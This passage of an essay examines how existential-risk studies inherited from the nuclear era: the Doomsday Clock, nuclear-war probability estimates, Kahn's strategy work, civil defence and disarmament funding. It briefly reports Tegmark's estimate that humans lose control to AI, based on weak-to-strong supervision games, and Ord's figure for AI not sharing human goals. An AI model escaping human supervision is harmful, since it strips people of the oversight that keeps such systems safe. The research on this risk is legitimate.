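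Researchers at Cambridge defended the Clock more warmly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), said in a story quoted by CSER that such rare or unprecedented events leave researchers with little data, but that the Clock was valuable because it relied on "solid scientific and geopolitical analysis". In the opening chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard and Bronson write that history shows we can turn back the Clock's hands, though Bronson was running the Bulletin at the time. Martin Rees, also at Cambridge, disliked the metaphor. The field as a whole therefore never rejected the Clock, and the harshest critics, such as Pinker and the Breakthrough Institute, came from outside the field.

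### Three in a million

Physicists considered the chance of destroying the world before the Bulletin existed. At a Berkeley meeting in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think it couldn't, but Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take the question to Arthur Compton.

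A nuclear fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in the Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, more than a year after the first bomb test. Even with assumptions that favoured ignition, they found that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion released it at every temperature they considered. They concluded that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, but wanted further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

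LA-602 gives a margin of safety but no probability. The famous probability comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had ever been such a chance. No known wartime calculation produces the figure, so Buck's account is better evidence of the risk Compton believed he would have accepted than of what the physicists calculated.

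Later researchers used the episode to examine how much to trust a reassuring calculation. In 2010 Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that the argument behind a tiny probability may be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one in 1,000 such calculations has a serious flaw. If the true risk in a flawed case is one in 1,000, the overall risk is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the calculated figure.

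Ord gives a nuclear example of this kind of error in *The Precipice*. The designers of the hydrogen bomb that contaminated the Japanese fishermen in 1954 expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. He compares this mistake with the correct calculation about the atmosphere and concludes that the physicists' methods weren't reliable enough to stake humanity's future on.

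Max Tegmark took a different lesson from Compton and urged AI companies to calculate the risk of losing control of their systems. In 2025 he and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build human-level AI ends with humans losing control of the Earth. They named it after Compton's number, which probably did not come from a calculation. Tegmark put the probability above 90%. His evidence came partly from games in which weaker AI systems tried to supervise stronger ones. With a large gap in ability, supervision worked about 52% of the time in the most favourable game and much less often in the others. To reach his estimate, he also had to judge how companies would behave and whether better methods of supervision would appear.

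### Estimating a war that has not happened

Putting a number on the risk of nuclear war can be useful even if the number is not exact. Scoblic and Mandel (2022) argue that estimating the chance of each step on the way to war helps officials see which decisions matter most. They concede that forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, and that nobody has yet fought a nuclear war. The atomic bombings of 1945 do not help much, because only one side had the bomb.

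Engineers already had a method for studying disasters that have not happened. A fault tree begins with the failure and works back through the events that could combine to cause it. Analysts estimate how often each event happens, then combine the estimates. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s to study how the launch system of the Minuteman nuclear missile might fail. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler used it in their 2013 study of war by false alarm, in which a warning system has to falsely report an attack and leaders have to believe the report long enough to launch. Their estimates ranged up to about 7% a year. If the risk had been that high throughout, the chance of getting through 70 years without such a war would have been less than 1%.

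The engineer Martin Hellman defended such rough estimates. He thought we could accept a one in 100 million chance per year that deterrence would fail, which is about the risk of being hit by an asteroid big enough to cause extinction. But at 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure during an 80-year life would be about 55%. Even with an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, we can still tell which of these situations we are closer to. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover more of the possible causes, describing 14 ways a war might begin and collecting 60 historical incidents that might have led to one.

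In *What Are the Odds?* (2013), the economist Carl Lundgren tried to estimate the total probability of nuclear war over the whole nuclear age. He began with the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and one in two, and his adviser McGeorge Bundy put it at one in 100. Lundgren weighted the two men's estimates equally, which gave about 21%, then lowered the figure because the crisis had passed without a major attack. He assumed that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as this one, and arrived at a 14% chance of nuclear war through deliberate escalation.

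For accidents, Lundgren gave every known or likely mishap a weight according to how easily someone might have mistaken it for an attack. The weights came to 100 units, and he counted only one actual mistake, on 26 September 1983. That night a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he had no hard evidence. Lundgren put the chance of an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War at 35%. When he removed the Petrov incident from the model, the figure fell to 15%.

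With the risk from conventional wars added, Lundgren's estimate for the 66 years from 1945 to 2011 was 61%. To turn this into a yearly risk, assume that the risk was the same every year. The chance of avoiding war for 66 years was 39%, so

chance of avoiding war in one year = 0.39^(1/66) ≈ 0.986.

That leaves a risk of nuclear war of about 1.4% a year. If it stayed the same for a century, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 76%.

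No nuclear war happened, but Lundgren estimated that a world with the same crises and warning systems would have had one 61% of the time. Holz thinks about the Cold War in the same way. He told Shapira that if we could run it many times, many of those times we would not make it through.

Sandberg also arrived at 1.4% a year in his 2015 article, but by a much simpler route. His result matches a standard calculation that starts by treating every yearly probability of nuclear war as equally likely, then accounts for 70 years without one, which gives 1 divided by 72. His 95% range, however, ran from 0.036% to 5.1% a year, so the chance of nuclear war over a century could be anywhere from 3.5% to more than 99%. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out a very high yearly risk, but it could be the result of either fairly low risk or luck.

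None of these figures is a risk of extinction. Lundgren's 61% covers any nuclear war, including one that ended after a few explosions. To cause an existential catastrophe, a war would have to escalate into an all-out exchange, and its effects would have to kill everyone or leave survivors who could never rebuild. Suppose, for illustration, that one nuclear war in three became all-out, and that one in 250 of those caused an existential catastrophe. Lundgren's 76% chance of nuclear war per century would then imply about a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe, which is Ord's figure for nuclear war. Someone can therefore believe that a nuclear war is likely but very unlikely to end humanity.

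### Ranking the dangers

Ord published his estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020. The main ones, for the next 100 years, are:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human goals | 1 in 10 |
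| All causes | 1 in 6 |

Ord wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. He gave them anyway because people understand words like "small" and "serious" very differently. In 1951, for example, American intelligence reported a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. When the analyst Sherman Kent asked his colleagues what they meant by the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

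On Ord's figures, nuclear war accounts for less than 1% of the total risk. A donor who went only by his table would spend very little on work to prevent it. But Ord also considered how one danger can increase another. Rival powers at war, for example, might build weapons they would otherwise have avoided. He thought that the possibility of war between great powers, which the table does not list, added more than one percentage point to the total risk this century, over ten times his figure for nuclear war alone.

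The largest attempt to replace one person's judgement with that of many people was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In 1984 Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later helped to lead the tournament, joined a National Research Council committee on preventing nuclear war, and he then began his work on forecasting. He noticed that neither hawks nor doves had expected a reformer like Gorbachev, but both sides could easily explain him afterwards. Tetlock wanted experts to make predictions that someone could check.

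The 2022 tournament had 169 participants. Eighty were experts, some on a particular danger and some on existential risk in general. The other 89 were "superforecasters", people who had predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests. Everyone first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. The organisers gave prizes for good arguments as well as accuracy. They also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because a correct forecast of extinction could not be rewarded afterwards.

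A catastrophe in the tournament meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists in the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
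| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The nuclear specialists rated a catastrophe about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, and they rated extinction more than seven times as likely. The two groups therefore disagreed more about what would follow a terrible war than about whether one would happen. Months of argument hardly brought them closer. People who choose to study a danger may already be more worried about it. Superforecasters learned their skill on questions that resolved within a year or two, where predicting little change usually works well.

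In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate. People who had forecast well did not hold noticeably different views on extinction from those who had forecast badly. Participants' records therefore could not settle which group to believe about 2100.

### False precision

A figure like 0.074% sounds like a measurement. Sandberg warned in 2015 that ordinary probability estimates for human-made dangers were inadequate and even "actively misleading". His own estimate of 1.4% relied on several assumptions, at least one of which he thought was probably wrong. He suggested that it might be better to call the risk of nuclear war "unacceptably high" without giving a number, which is much closer to the Bulletin's practice than to Ord's table.

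SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind such figures in 2020. They found no single best way to quantify existential risk, but found that researchers often repeated numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. Researchers can easily cite a number without including the assumptions behind it.

The best defence of using probabilities is that readers can see where forecasters disagree. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, a forecasting team called Samotsvety estimated that someone who stayed in London had about a 24 in a million chance of dying in a nuclear attack over the next month. Peter Scoblic worked through the same steps and reached a figure roughly ten times higher. Readers could see which steps he and the team disagreed about, and a Londoner could decide whether either estimate was high enough to justify leaving. When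 members of the Bulletin's board disagree, the public sees only the time they agreed on.

Forecasts about the near future can also be checked against what happens. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) see a use for forecasting in managing a crisis, where the questions concern specified events. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a nuclear test within a year can make enough other 10% predictions for people to check whether about one in ten comes true. Ord's table can't be checked this way because its estimates cover a century.

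Holz, who speaks for the Clock, has moved some way towards giving probabilities. When Shapira pressed him in 2026, he said he would be shocked if the chance of doom were below 20%, and that his own estimate was a distribution that peaked somewhere between 30% and 50%. He meant the end of civilisation from any cause, not extinction, and some people might survive without electricity or functioning governments. His estimate is still very high. The superforecasters gave only a 9% chance that a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and that would be a smaller disaster than the one Holz had in mind.

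This was Holz's personal estimate, and the board has not adopted it. He is also working on what he calls a "doomsday equation", which would set out each danger, the starting assumptions about it and how the dangers affect one another. He said that each danger alone gives a reasonable-sounding number, but that even mild connections between them change the result radically. For example, suppose the chance of a nuclear war over some period is 5% in a stable world and 20% in one where climate change has displaced many millions of people. If the chance of such displacement is 30%, the overall chance of war is 9.5%, almost double the figure for the stable world.

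Holz uses the same kind of probability in his work on cosmology, so he could have learned this way of thinking without existential-risk studies. His equation would still need starting assumptions from experts, who could disagree about them as much as they now disagree about the Clock's time. Shapira suggested that the Bulletin keep the Clock and publish a table translating its time into probabilities. Holz said he loved the idea and hoped the equation would one day help set the Clock.

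## Did the field also inherit from the nuclear strategists?

From the 1950s the atomic scientists argued with the civilian strategists who advised the US government on how to deter a nuclear war and how to fight one if deterrence failed. Many of these strategists worked at the RAND Corporation, which the Air Force funded. They compared military plans by cost and expected result, wrote imaginary histories of future wars and acted out crises in games. Existential-risk researchers use similar methods, so they may have taken some of them from people the scientists' movement opposed.

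### Kahn's limited catastrophe

Herman Kahn was the most famous of the strategists. He began at RAND as an assistant to Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who were working on the hydrogen bomb (Washington Examiner, *Nuclear Philosopher*, 2005). His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) sold 30,000 copies (Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010).

Many people assumed that an all-out war would kill everyone or end civilisation. Kahn (1959), in *How Many Can Be Saved*, called it a "limited catastrophe" instead, and thought its limits might depend on what a country had done beforehand. For at least the next 10 or 15 years, he expected that military and civil defences could come close to preserving "a reasonable semblance of our prewar society". A table in the 1960 book, headed "Tragic but distinguishable postwar states", matched American deaths with the time the economy would need to recover:

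| Deaths | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

About 180 million people lived in the United States at the time, so the last row describes a country that has lost nearly nine-tenths of its population. Kahn thought all seven outcomes would be tragic but that a government should still care which one it got. He also asked whether the survivors would envy the dead, and answered that with adequate preparation most survivors and their descendants could still live "normal and happy lives" (quoted in the Washington Examiner).

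Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who helped show in 1940 that an atomic bomb was feasible and later became a leading member of Pugwash, did not believe Kahn's recovery estimates. In *Agonising Misappraisal*, Peierls (1961) accepted Kahn's arithmetic but not his assumptions that the attacker would aim at military bases and spare most cities, that output would fall only in proportion to the resources destroyed, and that the government would still be able to ration food and fuel. Kahn also admitted that his study had treated radiation, destruction and casualties as if each occurred alone, and that if they all came together "one cannot help but have some doubts". Beard and Torres similarly complain that the atomic scientists tended to follow one chain of causes at a time.

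The question of recovery was still open in 1979, when the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, published *The Effects of Nuclear War* (reproduced by Atomic Archive). The office thought a few million survivors could sustain a fairly modern economy if conditions were favourable and they managed to organise themselves. But according to an appendix, also on Atomic Archive, analysts had not yet even "properly formulated" the problem of national recovery. Kahn's recovery times were therefore much less certain than a table of round numbers made them look.

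### Scenarios and the doomsday machine

Kahn called his imaginary histories "scenarios" and said they were aids to the imagination, not predictions. In a later book he arranged the possible steps from a minor crisis to all-out war as a 44-rung ladder. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that strategists like Kahn relied on leaders to choose rationally, which they might not do once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

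Kahn's best-known thought experiment was the doomsday machine, which *Air Force Magazine* reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). In it, the United States could spend $10 billion to bury a device able to kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off automatically if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil. Although no sane enemy would attack, Kahn rejected this seemingly ideal deterrent because nobody could control it and any failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He wanted readers to see that the official policy of answering aggression with an all-out nuclear strike had some of the same faults.

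In 1961 Kahn was sure that neither superpower had built a doomsday machine or would build one, according to an article on WTTW by Daniel Ellsberg, his former RAND colleague. Ellsberg later argued that the two arsenals had amounted to a doomsday machine all along, because smoke from burning cities could starve most of humanity. In the 1980s the Soviet Union also built Perimeter, which could order a retaliatory launch if the country's leaders were dead, though officers in a bunker still had to approve it.

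### The outrage and Kahn's reply

James Newman, an editor of *Scientific American*, called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder: how to plan it, how to commit it". Newman had been an ally of the atomic scientists in 1946, when he advised the Senate committee that produced the McMahon Act.

Kahn (1962), in *In Defense of Thinking*, complained that many critics asked only whether anyone should write a book like his, not whether he was right. He compared them to kings who punished messengers for bad news. He thought people who study war need the detachment of surgeons, who do not keep reminding themselves of a patient's wife and children while they operate. To those who wanted more awe, he replied that "one does not do research in a cathedral". He also argued that voters could not help decide whether to risk a war if experts discussed it only in secret, which the founders of the Bulletin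 had been saying since 1945.

This is a good answer to people who thought the subject forbidden, but not to Peierls, who had no objection to thinking about nuclear war but found Kahn's thinking unrealistic. Kahn was also less indifferent to morality than Newman believed. In a letter replying to a milder critic, *On Thermonuclear War* (1961), he wrote that dispassionate research and humane concern could not help much without each other. Some readers also drew a conclusion he had not intended. The editor Norman Podhoretz, quoted in Reason's *On Herman Kahn* (2005), said he would sooner use Kahn's work than the pacifists' to convince a sceptic that the balance of terror offered no security.

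### How much did existential-risk researchers take from him?

Like Kahn's table, Bostrom's 2002 paper distinguishes between disasters that most people would call unthinkable. Bostrom sorted risks by scope, from personal to global, and by whether the victims could endure them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is both global and terminal. None of Kahn's seven outcomes is existential, since the country eventually recovers in all of them. Kahn wanted to show that a war could fall well short of a terminal disaster, while Bostrom wanted to set existential risks apart from all others.

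Beard and Torres do not mention Kahn in their account of the concerned scientists or of how Bostrom came to write the paper. They trace the academic study of the future to H. G. Wells. Without a citation or a personal link, the resemblance between Kahn's table and Bostrom's categories does not show that Bostrom drew on Kahn.

It is harder to judge whether the field inherited its use of scenarios from the strategists, because the method spread so widely. Planners at the oil company Shell learned it partly from Kahn in the late 1960s, and many businesses and governments then took it up. In 2018 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran an exercise called Clade X, with money from Open Philanthropy. Former officials and other experts played presidential advisers facing an engineered virus, and by the end the imaginary epidemic had killed 150 million people. The organisers could have learned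 to do this from earlier public-health exercises rather than from Kahn.

Cost-effectiveness reasoning has a nearer ancestor in health economics, where researchers compare treatments by the cost of each year of healthy life they add. Jason Matheny applied this kind of reasoning to extinction in a 2007 paper. He assumed that 10 billion people could live at a time for another 1.6 million years, which comes to 16 quadrillion years of life. He put the chance that an asteroid would end humanity in the next century at one in a million, and supposed that a $20 billion defence system would halve it. On average the system would save

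16 quadrillion × 1/2,000,000 = 8 billion years of life,

at a cost of $2.50 each.

Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, became president of RAND in 2022. Open Philanthropy soon gave RAND millions of dollars for research on AI and biological risks. These events link the two traditions directly, but they happened twenty years after existential-risk studies began, and the people and money moved from that field to RAND. They are therefore not evidence of where the field's methods came from.

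The clearest acknowledged borrowing from the strategists is deterrence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states deter each other from racing to build superintelligent AI by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

### The shelter debates

In practice, the strategists and many of the atomic scientists were divided over preparing to survive a nuclear war. Kahn's *Some Specific Suggestions for Achieving Early Non-Military Defense Capabilities* (1958) proposed a federal programme costing about $500 million. But the critic Louis Menand, quoted by Daily Kos, wrote that Kahn's employer, RAND, was wary of civil defence because money for shelters would not go to the Air Force, and that President Eisenhower doubted anyone could survive a nuclear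 war.

In July 1961, during a dispute with the Soviet Union over Berlin, President Kennedy asked Congress for $207 million to mark and stock fallout shelters. Magazines printed plans for home shelters, and a Jesuit priest argued that a family could rightly use force to keep its neighbours out. Arthur Waskow attacked civil defence in a pamphlet, *Civil defense: Both red and dead* (Waskow, 1961). That November, nearly 200 academics in the Boston area warned in a newspaper advertisement that the shelters could not protect people and that trusting them would make war more likely. Congress paid for the first stage but refused most of the much larger sum Kennedy requested the next year.

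Physicists were divided. In 1951 the Bulletin devoted an issue to spreading out American cities to make them poorer targets. Eugene Wigner, who had helped Szilard with the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, led civil-defence research at Oak Ridge in Tennessee in the 1960s and thought good shelters could save tens of millions of lives.

The argument returned in 1982, when the Reagan administration proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years, mainly on plans to move people out of likely target areas before an attack. One official told a reporter that everyone would make it if there were enough shovels to dig shelters. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group, replied that hospitals could not treat the wounded and that the plans encouraged a dangerous illusion. Many towns and counties refused to take part, and the government gave up the evacuation plans within a few years. The British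 government cancelled a national civil-defence exercise in 1982 because so many local councils refused to join.

### Food and refuges

Existential-risk researchers have mostly agreed with Wigner that preparing is worthwhile, though they emphasize shelters less. In 2016 the engineer David Denkenberger, a co-founder of ALLFED, and his colleague Joshua Pearce estimated what it would cost to get ready to produce foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood. They assumed a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would cut world food production by 10%, rather than a full nuclear winter, and estimated that such a shortfall would kill about 500 million people. On those assumptions, planning, research and development would save a life for at most $400, compared with the few thousand dollars that well-run health charities needed.

 

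Denkenberger and Pearce had little data for several of these inputs, so they used wide ranges, and their estimate of the average number of lives saved runs from 1 million to 300 million. They also had to assume that governments would adopt the new foods in time. A later study led by Florian Jehn modeled seaweed farming after a much worse disaster, a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the model, seaweed still grew in tropical oceans, and within 9 to 14 months farms could supply food, animal feed and biofuel equivalent to 45% of humanity's food needs. The farms would need enormous amounts of rope and working factories to make it.

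Other researchers have studied refuges. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2008 that about 100 people in a shelter might be enough to repopulate the Earth if everyone else died. Nick Beckstead replied in 2015 that purpose-built refuges would help in few disasters, because submarines, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson studied whole islands instead, and found that Australia and New Zealand were among the most likely to be able to feed their people through a nuclear winter.

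Some of the evidence about recovery also resembles Kahn's. He pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt within about six years, as Wohlstetter notes. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill used the rebuilding of Hiroshima to show how resilient societies can be. Both places could get help from undamaged regions, which the survivors of a global catastrophe might not have.

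### Does protection make leaders take more risks?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when something protects you from the consequences. Opponents of shelters did not invent the idea that civil defence might have this effect. RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958) lists two possible benefits of protecting civilians, and the second is that it might "increase U.S. freedom of action" in foreign policy. According to Peierls, Kahn also wanted civil defence to make American nuclear threats more believable.

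Leaders who took a risk because of shelters are much harder to find. The Soviet Union had a far larger programme than the United States, and Goure (1963), in *The role of civil defense in Soviet strategy*, thought its purpose was to let the country survive a long war and gain the upper hand. But in 1978 American intelligence agencies concluded that the programme would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because those leaders could not be confident it would work. Switzerland built shelter places for its whole population without becoming more aggressive, though it had no nuclear weapons to threaten other countries with.

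During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy asked his civil-defence chief what could be done for people in cities within range of the missiles if the United States invaded Cuba. He was told that very little could be done at short notice. The exchange shows that a president could consider civil defence when deciding whether to attack, but not that better shelters would have changed Kennedy's decision. Officials sometimes claimed that the ability to limit damage in a war made crises safer. An official American study, *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, called this ability an apparent "stabilizing factor in recent crises". Its analysts knew of no evidence that the United States could have managed as well without its superiority, but this lack of evidence does not show that superiority helped.

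Research on everyday safety gives the moral-hazard argument only weak support. Some economists expected drivers who wore seat belts to drive more recklessly, but Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths without noticeably making drivers more reckless. This is a reason to doubt that moral hazard is inevitable, but it doesn't show that moral hazard is absent in a nuclear crisis, where a president is in a very different position from a driver.

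Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would kill 5 billion people, or 50 million deaths a year on average. If preparation would save half of the 5 billion, it would cause more deaths than it prevented only if it raised the annual chance of war above 2%. If it would save only a tenth, raising the chance to just over 1.1% would be enough. The most dangerous programme is therefore one that protects few people but that leaders believe is effective, which is what the Boston academics feared in 1961.

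When preparation would save many lives, the calculation supports Beard and Torres's view that opposing it makes more sense for a campaign than for risk management. But campaigners in 1961 and 1982 were judging particular government plans, which they had good reason to think would not work well.

Food research raises the problem in a different form. In 2012 Alan Robock and Owen Toon argued in the Bulletin that a country launching a large nuclear attack would starve its own people even if nobody fired back, which they called "self-assured destruction". Better emergency food might weaken that deterrent slightly, if leaders take nuclear winter into account at all. But many of the people who would go hungry live in countries without nuclear weapons, whose governments cannot start a nuclear war however well they prepare for one.

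## Why did the field keep apart from the peace and disarmament movement?

In July 2017, 122 countries without nuclear weapons voted at the United Nations for a treaty that bans the weapons, after a long campaign by peace groups and survivors of the atomic bombings. Existential-risk researchers mostly stayed out of that campaign. Those who work on nuclear risk usually favour risk reduction (making the weapons less likely to be used while they exist) over disarmament (abolishing them).

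### How far apart they were

Bostrom's 2002 paper hardly mentions the disarmament movement. When discussing how to respond to each danger, Bostrom calls reducing the risk of nuclear war a "well-recognized priority" with a vast literature, to which he has "nothing to add here". In the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, two of the 22 chapters deal with nuclear weapons, one on war and the other on terrorism.

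Toby Ord pays the movement more attention. In *The Precipice* he recalls that his parents took him on anti-nuclear marches in Australia when he was a small child. He writes that existential risk was a very influential idea in the twentieth century, but that because one risk dominated, "it all happened under the banner of nuclear war". The EA Forum's wiki entry on the disarmament movement quotes this remark and says the movement may have been the first social movement concerned with existential risk. Yet Ord recommends arms control rather than abolition. He wants governments to restore lapsed treaties, take American missiles off high alert and give international inspectors more resources.

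Funding was divided similarly. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $416 million in 2019, including about $40 million on risks from AI and $41 million on biosecurity. He put spending on all other global catastrophic risks, including nuclear war and extreme climate change, at about $11 million. Nobody seems to have counted the staff, but the Future of Humanity Institute had research groups on AI and biosecurity and none on nuclear weapons.

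### A movement past its peak

In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York for nuclear disarmament. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament had around 100,000 members in 1984 and about a third as many by 2000. Ord writes that the conversation faded when the Cold War ended and the danger seemed to diminish. He is writing in hindsight, but the timing of the campaign's decline fits his account. A philosopher who took up human extinction in the late 1990s could easily have had no contact with disarmament campaigners.

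The movement's decline doesn't explain why the distance lasted. In 2007, when Bostrom's institute was two years old, four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called in *The Wall Street Journal* for a world without nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began the same year, and President Obama endorsed the goal in 2009. Abolition was more respectable than it had been in decades, but the new research centres showed little interest.

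The remaining movement was also made up mostly of professionals. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, finds that little had changed since the 1980s, with a few poorly funded grassroots groups, a small number of think tanks and a handful of funders. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that the same people have led the nuclear field for decades and that it has not built public political power behind its aims. Existential-risk researchers looking for allies in the 2010s would have met more policy analysts than protesters.

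### Safer technology or less of it

The transhumanist founders wanted powerful technologies and feared losing them. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people probably cannot stop a technology with large commercial potential, and should instead try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. A campaign whose main demand was abolition would not have appealed to people who thought this way.

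The founders' own writings document this outlook, but it is an inference that it kept them apart from the disarmament movement. Nuclear weapons have no commercial market, and nobody needs them to cure ageing or settle space, so a transhumanist could consistently want to abolish them. The two groups probably differed more in temperament than in principle, especially since many anti-nuclear campaigners also opposed nuclear power.

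### Low on the list

Existential-risk researchers have been much more explicit about another reason, which is that they expected humanity to survive a nuclear war. In 2015 Armstrong denied that such a war would be a true doomsday, on the grounds that "humans and even nations are surprisingly resilient", and he presented this as the view of his colleagues at the Oxford institute too.

The evidence on extinction is less settled than that, and a nuclear war could also make other disasters more likely. Toma relays an argument from Carl Robichaud, who runs nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and is close to effective altruism. Robichaud's argument is that after one nuclear war, leaders would do almost anything to feel safe from the next. They might build a surveillance state or hand more decisions to AI systems that nobody fully controls. Someone who cares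 only about humanity's long-term survival could therefore still have a strong reason to prevent a nuclear war.

The low ranking of nuclear weapons explains why researchers spent little time on them, but not why those who did work on them preferred risk reduction to abolition.

### Was nuclear work really less neglected?

Effective altruists prefer neglected problems, those that receive few resources, because an extra dollar should achieve more there. Bostrom's remark about the vast nuclear literature is an early version of this reasoning. In 2013, to illustrate how neglected his own subject was, he reported that a database of academic papers held far more on dung beetles than on "human extinction". But a search for that phrase would miss most of what the disarmament movement and its critics had written about the end of the world, because they wrote in terms of nuclear war.

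According to Toma, private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. The foundation has put its share higher, at about 45%. It had supported the field since 1984, with nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In 2021 it announced that it would leave after a final round of about $30 million in grants.

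The yearly totals vary a lot. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists these figures from a database kept for peace and security funders:

| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

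Most of the decline came before MacArthur announced its departure. Some of the decline may not be real, since foundations often report their grants late and a single large grant can inflate one year's total.

When the field began, the neglectedness claim was correct for AI. Hardly anyone funded work on AI's dangers in 2002, and Elon Musk's $10 million in 2015 was a very large gift for the time. But by 2019, effective altruists alone were spending nearly as much on AI risk as all private donors gave to nuclear issues in an average year. Once the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear work, the claim was hard to defend based only on private funding.

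Its defenders can point to government spending. 80,000 Hours guessed that the world spends the equivalent of $1 billion to $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. If the true figure is about $4 billion, private donors supplied only about 1% of the total, and MacArthur's exit made little difference to it. Toma instead compares the $42 million a year she expected private donors to give after MacArthur's exit with the $63.4 billion a year the United States spends on nuclear forces. She thinks private donors are needed as a check on governments that pursue narrow national interests. So the answer depends partly on whether money spent on deterrence counts as money spent on preventing war, as people who trust deterrence largely believe and abolitionists deny.

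Donors close to effective altruism responded to MacArthur's withdrawal. Longview expected to give around $10 million a year, and with that money included, Toma predicted a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that the Future Fund, a grant-maker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had planned to add a similar amount. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and according to the post, almost no nuclear funding with an approach inspired by effective altruism remained. By late 2024, nearly half of the ten main organisations in MacArthur's final round had found some replacement money, but the MacArthur Foundation still expected the field to have far fewer resources.

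### Respectability and donors

A research centre that wanted to advise ministers had reasons to avoid protest. In Britain, unilateral nuclear disarmament had divided the Labour Party for decades before the party dropped the policy in 1989. A centre that endorsed it after that would have opposed both main parties. In 2017 researchers linked to the Oxford institute wrote a report on existential risk and diplomacy with support from Finland's foreign ministry. Its three main recommendations covered research on artificially cooling the planet, planning for engineered pandemics and drawing international attention to existential risk, and none concerned nuclear weapons.

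This explanation is also an inference, since nobody involved seems to have said that they avoided the disarmament movement to protect their access or reputation. Martin Rees is a good counterexample, because he had belonged to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and still became president of the Royal Society and a member of the House of Lords.

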